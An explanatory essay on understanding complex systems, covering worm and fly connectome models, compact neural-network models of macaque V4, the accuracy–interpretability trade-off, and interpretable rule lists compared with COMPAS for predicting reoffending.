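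Registers are further up, and each stores one such number. Above them are instructions, such as "add this number to the accumulator". The 6502 has 56 kinds of instruction, and a programmer can write a game with them without knowing what a gate is. Hobbyists have written programs that follow the same instructions on a modern laptop, and these programs can run the old games without any of the original transistors. The instructions also give the chip the compact description that Lillicrap and Kording ask for.

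Jonas and Kording mention another set of levels, from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, which consists of three questions about the same system: what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. An adder's problem is finding the sum of two numbers, its procedure is to work column by column and carry, and its physical parts are an arrangement of gates. Breaking a transistor provides evidence about the third question, but the result is hard to interpret without answers to the first two. *Neuroscience needs behavior* points out that researchers already knew the chip's procedure and could draw it as a flow chart, but nobody has a chart like that for an animal.

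### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, which it uses to find food, mate and escape danger. According to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, John White, in Sydney Brenner's research group, produced a nearly complete map of its neural connections in 1986. Researchers later filled in gaps, including a large one in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. They can recognise the same neurons in different worms, which makes the animal unusually convenient to study.

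Scientists have been trying to simulate the worm for over 25 years, with little success. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of its neurons are still unknown. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as still unresolved.

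One reason is that a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how they affect each other. At a synapse, the contact point between two neurons, one cell can excite or inhibit the other, strongly or weakly, quickly or slowly. The hallway lamp network likewise needed the right weights as well as the right wiring. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review of brain wiring maps, explains that modelers have to use the chemical a neuron probably releases to guess whether each connection excites or inhibits, and the number of contacts to guess how strong it is. Either guess can be wrong. For example, the worm's AFD neuron has the machinery to inhibit the AIY neuron but in practice excites it.

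The diagram also leaves out signals that don't travel along the wiring. Neurons release small molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell that has the right receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps this "wireless" network. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, neurons have more wireless connections than synaptic ones on average.

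### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons, which the wiring diagram can't show. They bred worms in which every neuron responded to a pulse of light and glowed more brightly when active. They held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes, activated a different neuron every 30 seconds, and watched the others.

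The researchers tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The true number is probably higher, because their standard of proof was strict and many pairs were too variable to classify. A neuron might respond to one pulse but not the next, and sometimes the direction of the response changed.

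Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram and the best available guesses about the signs, strengths and timing of the connections. The simulation included indirect routes, because a signal can pass through several neurons on its way. Pairs of neurons for which it predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly, but the overall agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the predictions scored below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the signs and strengths to fit the measurements helped, but the agreement was still poor.

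Randi and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides in the usual way. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of normal worms, though still not well. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections. Activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would not respond, and these responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. Another 53 pairs of neurons seemed to communicate entirely outside the wiring.

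There are reasons to be careful with these results. The genetic changes made the worms sluggish. They crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their signals may be unusual too. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the simulation, because in a large fraction of the neuron pairs directly connected in the diagram, one neuron showed no response when the experimenters activated the other.

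### What models of the worm can do

The wiring turned out to be more useful than the 2023 results suggested. The Transmitter reported in August 2025 that Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues had trained a model on part of the atlas data, allowing it to use only connections in the real diagram. It predicted the remaining responses, including some between neurons with no direct connection. Versions with scrambled wiring, or with no wiring constraint, did badly. So the diagram contains a lot of information about how signals travel, but people need measurements of activity to extract it. The model also predicts the worm's neural responses without explaining them. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, commented that only the model knows where the cause and effect come from.

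Other researchers have made progress by modelling part of the worm or a few of its behaviours. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a network of about 15 neurons, driven by more than 100 others, that reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backwards. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) models the changing shape of the worm's body from recorded neural activity. Its model focuses on neurons known to be involved in crawling and turning, because each experiment records only some of the neurons, which makes it hard to learn a model of them all.

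In October 2025, Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording argued in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that the existing data is too limited to model the whole worm. Researchers have measured the wiring, the active genes and the neural activity in different animals, so the results are hard to combine. New tools could measure all three in the same worm. If Boyden and Kording are right, some of what people don't know about the worm is due to missing data rather than a limit on what they can understand.

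But even a model that behaves like a whole animal might not explain anything. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to the simulated body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's legs into the worm's sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the simulated neurons can't have been doing what they do in a worm. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked as well as the worm's. They built the simulation to warn that realistic behaviour is weak evidence that a model works the way the animal does.

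The worm also makes it hard to blame these difficulties on the limits of self-understanding. Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain wiring at Harvard, suggests in Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* (2021) that perhaps no machine can have an output more sophisticated than itself, and compares understanding a brain to understanding New York City. But people easily meet Hayek's condition of being more complex than what they explain, since a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 300 million for each one in the worm, and they still haven't been able to understand the worm.

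### A fly's visual system predicted from its wiring

A model of the fruit fly's visual system shows how much a wiring diagram can explain when researchers also know what the system is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections taken from wiring data. They used the neurotransmitters and receptors in the cells to estimate whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

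They still didn't know how quickly each type of neuron reacts, how active it is at rest, or how strong a single synapse is. Because the same pattern of cells repeats across the eye, they assumed that neurons of the same type share these values. This left only 734 unknown numbers, which they found by training the network to detect movement in clips from an animated film, without using any recordings from flies.

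Lappalainen and colleagues then compared the behaviour of the simulated neurons with the results of 26 earlier studies. Fly neurons tend to respond more strongly either to brightening or to darkening, and the median prediction of the ten best models was correct for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had measured this preference. The models also identified the two well-known families of motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5. But at least one simulated cell type, Tm4, responded to brief flashes in the wrong direction.

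Accurate predictions required both the correct wiring and training on the task. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the unknown numbers could predict whether cells preferred light or dark, but were bad at predicting which direction of movement cells preferred. Models trained on the task but given only a rough diagram of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

The simulation also provides an explanation that a person can follow. For example, one kind of T4 cell detects upward movement. Signals from the middle of its small patch of the image excite it quickly, while signals from just above the middle inhibit it after a delay. A bright edge moving upwards reaches the middle first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving downwards triggers the inhibition first, so when the edge reaches the middle, the inhibition largely cancels the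 excitation. This agrees with experiments on real flies.

Even so, the wiring and the task didn't settle which direction this cell prefers. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models, and in some of them the cell preferred downward movement or had no preference. The group of models with the correct direction had the lowest average error on the film clips, but only slightly, at 5.297 compared with 5.316 for the group with the direction reversed. Measuring one real cell's preferred direction is enough to choose between the groups, and it also settles how two other cell types respond to light and dark.

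They also knew which task to train the network on, because neuroscientists had studied motion detection in flies for decades. For many of the worm's neurons, nobody knows the task. Sparse wiring may also help. In a test on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, Lappalainen and colleagues tried to recover each neuron's activity from the wiring and the task alone. The correlation with the true activity was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 per cent did. With rough estimates of the connection strengths as well, it was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

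### Whether the chip is a fair comparison

The chip has more than ten times as many transistors as the worm has neurons, but people understand the chip far better. So the number of parts alone doesn't determine whether people can understand a system. The chip is also evidence against the complexity claim, since it can run any program that fits in its memory.

Comparing neurons with transistors may understate the worm's complexity. The chip has one type of transistor, with three terminals, while a neuron is a living cell with complicated chemistry, so a complete description of the worm might be much longer than one of the chip. But modern processors contain tens of billions of transistors, and engineers still work with them level by level. Adding parts to a system that has levels doesn't make it unreadable in the way the complexity claim suggests.

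A more serious objection is that people designed the chip, whereas brains evolved. The point could simply be that engineers have the chip's plans. Plans do help, but the enthusiasts who photographed the 6502 recovered its circuits from the chip itself, helped by a good idea of what to look for. Jonas and Kording similarly say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, took this approach with the fly, using its wiring to predict that six types of cell belong to a circuit for recognising shapes. Experimenters can now test this prediction.

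The objection could also mean that only designed systems have levels to find. Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on stray interference, supports this. The fly's motion detectors are evidence against it, because they also evolved and people can explain them without describing every molecule. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) is also encouraging. In a simulation based on the fly's wiring, small groups of neurons worked largely independently, and stimulating one group had little effect on the rest. Experimenters still have to test this in living flies. In the worm, the groups of neurons that the wiring suggests mostly don't match the groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, its feeding organ.

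Evolution can therefore produce parts that people can understand separately, but it doesn't have to, and nobody knows whether a whole brain divides up as neatly as a processor. Nobody knows this about artificial neural networks either, since training rewards them for doing a task well, not for being organised in levels. Unlike worm researchers, people who study these networks can measure everything in them, but they may still not know which parts to look for, which is the problem Jonas and Kording had with the chip.

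## Network models of the visual cortex

Researchers could explain the fly's motion detectors partly because they knew what those cells were for. In monkeys and people, signals from the eyes pass through a series of brain areas that together recognise objects, but what most of the cells contribute is much less clear. Many cells in V1, the first of these areas in the cortex, respond to edges at a particular angle. Cells in V4, about halfway along, respond best to features such as curves, textures and colours. The inferior temporal cortex, or IT, is near the end, and some of its cells respond to faces and other whole objects.

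A simple hand-built model works fairly well for the retina and V1 but fails for V4 and IT. It adds up the light in one part of the image, subtracts the light in another part, and converts the result into a firing rate.

### Predicting neurons with an image classifier

The approach that replaced it starts with a network that engineers have trained to name the objects in photographs, using no brain data. Neuroscientists show photographs to a monkey, record how strongly each neuron responds, and run the same photographs through the network. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of one layer's activations to the recorded responses. They then test this sum on photographs they left out of the fitting, so it can't do well just by memorising.

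In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues used this method to predict nearly half of the explainable variation in IT responses, far more than the hand-built models they compared. The last layer of their network best predicted IT and a middle layer best predicted V4, although nobody had trained the network to resemble a brain.

"Explainable" matters because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture, and no model can predict this variation. Researchers correct for it, so that a score of 1 means predicting everything about the response that depends on the picture. *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (Cowley, Stan and colleagues, 2023) tested several object-recognition networks on V4 neurons in macaque monkeys. The best of them, ResNet50, scored 0.45 on the typical neuron.

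Cowley and colleagues then trained a model on recordings from the neurons. It passes the output of a middle layer of ResNet50 to a group of smaller networks and averages their predictions. The training data came from 44 recording sessions with three macaques and about 78,000 different pictures, some of which they chose because the smaller networks disagreed about them. The score rose to 0.60, but the model had 60 million parameters, and they asked whether they had simply replaced one complicated system with another.

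### Chirimuuta's argument for a trade-off

The philosopher Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues for a version of the trade-off claim, that more capable models tend to be harder to understand. She borrows a test from physics, by which scientists understand a theory if they can tell roughly what it predicts in a given situation without doing the exact calculation. A machine that predicted every observation perfectly but gave no sense of how it did so would fail this test. She supports her argument with two case studies.

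The motor cortex helps to control movement. Engineers record from it so that a person can move a cursor or a robotic arm by intending to. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron fires most for one direction of intended movement, and less the further the movement is from that direction. If a "down" neuron fires strongly and a "left" neuron fires moderately, the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. The method also assumes that all directions have equal numbers of neurons, which is false, but it worked surprisingly well for decades. A later method used the path of the movement so far to smooth out noise. Engineers then trained recurrent networks, which have feedback loops, to convert the neural activity directly into movement. These networks were faster and more accurate, but their designers couldn't say how a given neuron's firing affected the result.

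Her other case is vision, where the hand-built model of V1 predicts responses to dots and bars but does badly with photographs. Researchers added terms for how neurons inhibit each other, but that wasn't enough. Neural networks did much better. One network, trained on the responses of retinal cells to flickering static, even made fairly good predictions for films of natural scenes.

According to Chirimuuta, the older models are easier to understand than trained networks. People can draw them as circuits and write down the whole function. Their assumptions about what the neurons do are explicit, and their output is roughly proportional to their input. Trained networks have none of these properties. Researchers can use them to predict how a neuron would respond to a new picture, but not to explain why the neuron computes this function rather than another.

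Researchers might one day extract the function from the network, but she doesn't think this would remove the trade-off. The equation would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, so looking at it wouldn't give anyone a feel for what the neuron does. She expects the same problem in other sciences wherever the system is complicated and people want to predict its behavior outside the laboratory, though she accepts that some scientific models are both accurate and easy to understand.

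This argument works only if the neuron's true function is so complicated that no short model can approximate it well. Chirimuuta infers this because simple models have failed and large ones have succeeded. But a large model can succeed even if some of its parts are unnecessary, so her cases don't show how small an accurate model could be.

### Understanding a model and understanding a brain

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that more accurate models may be harder to understand, but they deny that this stops neuroscientists from reaching their goal of understanding the brain. A model that takes years to interpret might still teach neuroscientists more about the brain than one they can understand immediately.

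Crook and Kästner imagine two scientists trying to predict a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds two numbers, which he does perfectly in his head, but its predictions are poor. Alice's model has five terms. She sometimes mixes up the multipliers and always forgets the last term, yet her predictions are better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, despite understanding her own model less well.

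The example doesn't settle much, because it relies on taking Alice's better predictions as a sign of better understanding, and Chirimuuta disputes that the two go together. Alice can also work through most of her model in her head, which nobody can do with a model that has 60 million parameters.

Their example from research on short-term memory is more convincing. Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to remember items over a delay. In some of the networks, recent activity could briefly change the strength of a connection. All the networks remembered the items despite distractions, but the performance of those with this mechanism declined more gradually as connections failed, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. The comparison produced evidence about how brains hold memories without anyone having to follow the computation in any of the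 networks.

Crook and Kästner propose a cycle in which researchers train a network on a task that animals perform, compare its behaviour with the animals', work out how the network does the task, and test whether the brain does it the same way. The third step is the uncertain one. They point to successes in understanding small parts of image classifiers, but admit that it is an empirical question whether complex models will deepen our understanding of the brain.

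### Whether short explanations are the wrong goal

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that neuroscientists are wrong to look for short, readable rules. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 50,000 neurons with around 6,000 adjustable connections each, or 300 million in total. In their view, the brain uses these connections to fit its experience directly, without discovering the rules that produced it. They think it handles a new situation by interpolating, which means estimating an answer from similar cases it has already met.

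Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, which repeats forever, using only points with *x* between −5 and 5. Within that range, the network predicted new points as well as the formula for the curve did, but outside it the predictions were useless. They then kept the sine wave in the middle and continued it on both sides with a curve made by random steps. After they retrained the network on points from −15 to 15, it predicted new points across the whole range, while the sine formula would have failed on most of it.

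They think people recognise faces in much the same way as a neural network does. A network trained only on Western faces would do worse on East Asian ones, and people find it harder to recognise faces from groups they rarely meet. On this view, we are good at recognising the kinds of faces we know, but have no general theory of faces that would work on other kinds.

Hasson and colleagues also prefer to call an artificial network a "glass box" rather than a "black box", because researchers can inspect every weight in it. Like Lillicrap and Kording, they recommend explaining networks by how people design and train them. They compare this to evolution, where a few principles account for an enormous variety of organisms without giving a simple formula for each one.

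Like Lillicrap and Kording's advice, this doesn't explain what a particular network has learned. Even the sine-wave network has a short, useful description of what it learned: it follows the curve between −5 and 5, and nobody should trust it outside that range. This description predicts what the network will do, even if, as Hasson and colleagues would say, the curve is a property of the training data and not of the network.

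The number of connections in the cortex is also weaker evidence of complexity than it seems. It indicates how much the brain can adjust as it learns, but a neuron might learn to do something fairly simple.

### Shrinking the model of V4

Cowley and colleagues tested this possibility by shrinking their 60-million-parameter model as far as they could. They used it to predict each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs, then trained a much smaller network for each neuron to reproduce those predictions. They repeatedly removed the parts of each small network that contributed least and retrained the rest, stopping when performance had fallen 5 per cent below the large model's.

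The resulting compact models had about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the original, or roughly 12,000 each. The score for the typical neuron fell from 0.60 to 0.55, still well above the 0.45 of ResNet50, which is about 500 times larger than a compact model. The work appeared in Nature on 25 February 2026, according to Diamond's announcement for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

The researchers still needed the large model to train the small one. When they trained the small network directly on the monkeys' responses, it memorised the limited data and scored only 0.11. The large model could supply predictions for as many photographs as they liked, and with enough predictions the small network learned the pattern. This suggests a way to reconcile the result with Hasson and colleagues' view, since a system may need a great many parameters to learn a task but far fewer to perform it.

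Cowley and colleagues also tested the compact models in new experiments on the monkeys. They searched 500,000 photographs for the one each model predicted would excite its neuron most. The neurons responded about 2.4 times as strongly to the chosen photographs as to random ones. Barely visible changes to a photograph could raise a neuron's response by 84 per cent or lower it by 33 per cent on average, in the direction the model predicted. The models were less reliable for artificial pictures designed to excite a neuron as much as possible. They predicted stronger responses to these pictures than to the best photographs, but the responses tended to be about equal.

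### How the dot detector works

A compact model consists mostly of filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect a local pattern. The typical model has 164 filters, few enough to draw in a single diagram. The early layers have many filters, which are similar from one model to the next, while the later layers have only a few, which combine the earlier results differently for each neuron. In a version where all the neurons shared early layers, 30 shared filters were enough to beat ResNet50.

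One of the models responds strongly to small dots but not to large ones. Cowley and colleagues found no dot-shaped filter in the model that would explain this. They switched off the filters one at a time and found that one filter in the fourth layer was essential for telling dot sizes apart. No single filter in the third layer was essential, and the model could still distinguish the sizes with 40 of that layer's 54 filters switched off together, so they looked closely at six of those that mattered most.

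Four of the six filters detect the curved corners at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right of a dot. The corners of a small dot are so close together that the signals from these filters overlap and add up to a strong response, while the signals from a large dot are too far apart to overlap. The other two filters detect the long edges of a large dot and reduce the response further. A very small dot produces too little activity to matter.

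This explanation passes Chirimuuta's test. Anyone who has read it can predict, without calculating anything, that the response will rise and then fall as a dot grows. It fits in a simple circuit diagram and explains why the model ignores large dots. The full equation still has thousands of terms, as she expected, but people can understand this part of the model's behaviour without reading it.

There is still some trade-off, because the compact models are slightly less accurate than the large one and harder to understand than the old model of V1. But they are both smaller and more accurate than ResNet50, which means many of the parameters in that kind of model didn't improve accuracy on these neurons. Chirimuuta is right that the simplest models fail here, but that doesn't mean an accurate model has to be too complicated to understand.

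### What this says about the human brain

All the neurons came from three macaques. The experiments don't show that human V4 works the same way, although the two species' visual systems have a lot in common. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Cowley wanted a model his team could understand, and compared the mystery of AI systems to that of "our own brain".

Human evidence is much coarser. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues used brain scans to see which of 62 pictures of objects produce similar patterns of activity in people's IT. They compared these patterns with nine network designs, and after training and fitting, all nine predicted the human data well. Any of them would therefore be useful for prediction, but it is hard to tell which, if any, is like the brain. Networks can also behave unlike people. Crook and Kästner note that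 people tend to recognise objects by shape, while image networks have tended to rely on texture.

Even for macaques, a compact model covers only one neuron's response to a picture during a tenth of a second. It leaves out attention, learning and eye movements, and it doesn't explain how the animal recognises what it sees. A score of 0.55 also leaves much of the explainable response unexplained. Carnegie Mellon University, where part of the team works, says the compact models let the researchers examine the visual system's inner workings, but the workings they examined directly were the model's. A real neuron could detect dots by a different method that gives similar responses.

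But the models do predict how neurons are wired. If Cowley and colleagues are right, cells that detect corners should excite a dot-detecting neuron in V4, cells that detect large edges should inhibit it, and many different V4 neurons should receive input from the same cells in earlier areas. Experimenters could test these predictions in macaques by tracing the connections or disrupting them. Testing them in people would be much harder, because an ordinary brain scan averages over many thousands of neurons.

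## Predicting reoffending with a few rules or with a black box

Cowley and colleagues made their model of V4 thousands of times smaller and lost little accuracy. This counts against the claimed trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, which many people who build prediction tools for hospitals, banks and courts still believe in. That belief comes in large part from a statistician's essay and a government agency's chart.

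### How the trade-off became received wisdom

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, estimated that 98 per cent of statisticians began by assuming a formula for the process that produced their data. He wanted them to judge a method by how well it predicts new cases, even if nobody can understand how it makes its predictions.

Breiman's main example compares decision trees with random forests. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answer to the last, and ends in a prediction. Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a tree about delays in criminal trials. One of its questions picked out a slow district, and as Breiman was leaving, he heard a judge say he had known those people were dragging their feet. A random forest grows perhaps 100 trees, with some randomness in how it picks the questions, and combines their predictions by vote. Breiman gave single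 trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and he gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

He compared the two on ten data sets, including these five:

| Data set | Cases | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Types of glass | 214 | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 20,000 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
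| Handwritten digits | 9,298 | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman concluded that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods", and called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. He advised getting the accuracy first and then studying the complex model to find out how the inputs relate to the outcome. He did not make the worth claim.

Fifteen years later, the trade-off influenced how DARPA spent its research money. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The day after the call's release, Gunning (2016) showed possible applicants the chart of learning methods in a presentation also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The slide labels explainability as "notional", meaning that nobody had measured it. DARPA wanted to pay for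 methods that would beat the trade-off, so it didn't regard the trade-off as unavoidable.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks the chart did harm anyway. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that it uses no data and has no units on either axis. She also doubts that anyone could produce such a chart fairly, since it would mean comparing a 1984 tree-growing algorithm with a 2018 deep network. In her view, the belief in a trade-off has led many researchers to give up on readable models without trying to build one.

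### COMPAS and a list of three rules

American courts use COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It relies on 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, which it labels low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

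Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a readable model that could do the same job. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. The task was to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list:

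1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Suppose Tom is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for the first rule, but the second applies, so the list predicts a new charge. If he had only one prior offence, none of the first three rules would apply and the list would predict no new charge. Tom's lawyer can work this out in court without a computer. She can also point out that the prediction would change on Tom's 23rd birthday, although it is hard to argue that his risk of reoffending changes that day.

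CORELS gives each possible list a score, and the lowest score wins:

score = share of people the list gets wrong + 0.005 × number of rules.

CORELS therefore keeps a rule only if it corrects the predictions for at least half a per cent of the people, or about 31 of the roughly 6,200 it learns from at a time. It builds lists one rule at a time from about 122 candidate conditions. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.35, and the first two rules of another list already predict wrongly for 36 per cent of people. Later rules can't correct those errors, so CORELS discards every list that starts with those two rules.

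With shortcuts like this, CORELS finds the best list in about a second and takes about a minute to prove that no other list scores better on the training data. Trying every list of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years. Researchers sometimes use the term "interpretability tax" for the accuracy lost or the extra computing needed to make a model readable. Here the tax was mostly extra computing. Angelino and colleagues estimate that the same search would have taken 13.5 days on a 1984 computer.

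### How accurate the short models are

To test the lists, Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts. They trained CORELS on nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent of the time, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge.

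This comparison slightly favours CORELS, which learned from Broward County's own records, while experts designed COMPAS for general use. It also loses information by reducing COMPAS's ten-point scale to yes or no. COMPAS may also be the wrong model for testing the trade-off claim. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are secret. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could understand COMPAS if Equivant published it.

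The other methods in the same experiment are a better test, because some of them really are hard to understand. Angelino and colleagues also ran random forests, support vector machines, boosted models (which combine many weak predictors) and several others on the Broward data, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The results varied much more between tenths of the data than between methods.

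Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, reached a similar result with a different kind of model, logistic regression, which does the same calculation as a single neuron in the hallway lamp network and treats the output as a probability. Given only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, it did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a version with seven inputs was right 66.6 per cent of the time, against 65.4 per cent for COMPAS.

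Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, 1,000 in all. They were correct about 62 per cent of the time. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues saw the study as an attack on statistical prediction tools in general and wrote a reply, but the formula with two inputs is a statistical tool too. The finding about people seems more fragile than the finding about the formula. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a 2020 replication, found that algorithms beat people on three other data sets.

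The short list also helps to explain a dispute about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. The CORELS lists make the same kind of error without using race, and none of the best lists used it even when Angelino and colleagues made it available. The lists use age and prior offences, and on average black defendants in the data were younger and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6). This doesn't settle whether it is fair to use those facts, but people can debate that because they can read the lists and see which facts they use.

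### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A common alternative is to keep the black box and build a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin thinks courts and hospitals should not rely on this. Like Rao, she argues that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person receiving it can't tell which.

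A rough explanation can still be useful. A more serious problem is that an explanation can predict a black box's output well and still be wrong about how the model produced it. Since race is correlated with age and criminal record, a rule such as "this person is black, so the model predicts an arrest" might match many outputs of a model that never uses race. Rudin believes ProPublica made this mistake. ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and record, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But it assumed that risk changes with age in a straight line, which doesn't seem to be true of COMPAS.

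Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the picture mattered but not why the network's answer was "Siberian husky".

Her other arguments are about how people use the scores. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this, so they can't adjust for it properly. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If a clerk gets one answer in a hundred wrong, independently each time, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake.

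Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well readable models do on the same task. This seems hard to object to, because it would show in each case whether choosing a readable model means losing accuracy. Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She has worked on many such problems, so her report is informative, but it is still one researcher's experience.

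### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Breiman's essay offers a starting point for resolving his own dilemma, because it shows that many different models can be about equally accurate. A statistician who wants the best formula using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Usually many of the resulting formulas are within 1 per cent of the best, but they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights and got 32 different solutions with about the same error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event.

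Researchers now define the Rashomon set as all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

*R* = all *f* in *F* such that *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*.

Here *F* is the collection of models under consideration, *L* is the loss, *f*\* is the best model in the collection, and *ε* is how much extra loss the user will accept.

Breiman saw the effect mainly as a problem, because it leaves people unsure which story to believe. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses it to argue that simple, accurate models are often available. Suppose a model has a single weight, which counts as simple if it has only one decimal place. If every value from 2.31 to 2.46 works about equally well, the simple weight 2.4 works too. If only values from 2.41 to 2.43 work, no simple weight does. In general, if every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance, and the Rashomon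 set contains a ball with that radius, the set must contain a simple model.

The argument needs both a large set of good models and some simple models that perform nearly as well as the complex ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which one can prove that a simple model exists before searching for it. It also notes that many standard algorithms perform about equally well on a vast number of data sets. The Broward records are one such data set, and CORELS found a simple model for them.

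### Why noise helps

Two defendants with the same age and record can have different futures if an old friend draws one into a crime and the other gets a job. A model that uses only age and record makes the same prediction for both, so it can't be right about both. Statisticians call this kind of unpredictability noise, and it shrinks the differences in accuracy between models.

Suppose that, without noise, one model would be wrong for 5 per cent of people and another for 10 per cent, but chance reverses 30 per cent of the outcomes. The first model is then wrong where it would have been right but the outcome was reversed (0.95 × 0.3), and where it would have been wrong and the outcome was not reversed (0.05 × 0.7), which totals 32 per cent. The same calculation gives 34 per cent for the second model. The gap has shrunk from five percentage points to two, so a user who accepts any model within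 three points of the best can now choose either.

Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to measure. Each test set in the CORELS experiment had about 690 people, and accuracy was near 66 per cent. At that size and accuracy, chance alone shifts the result by about 1.8 points either way, which is almost exactly the variation that Angelino and colleagues observed.

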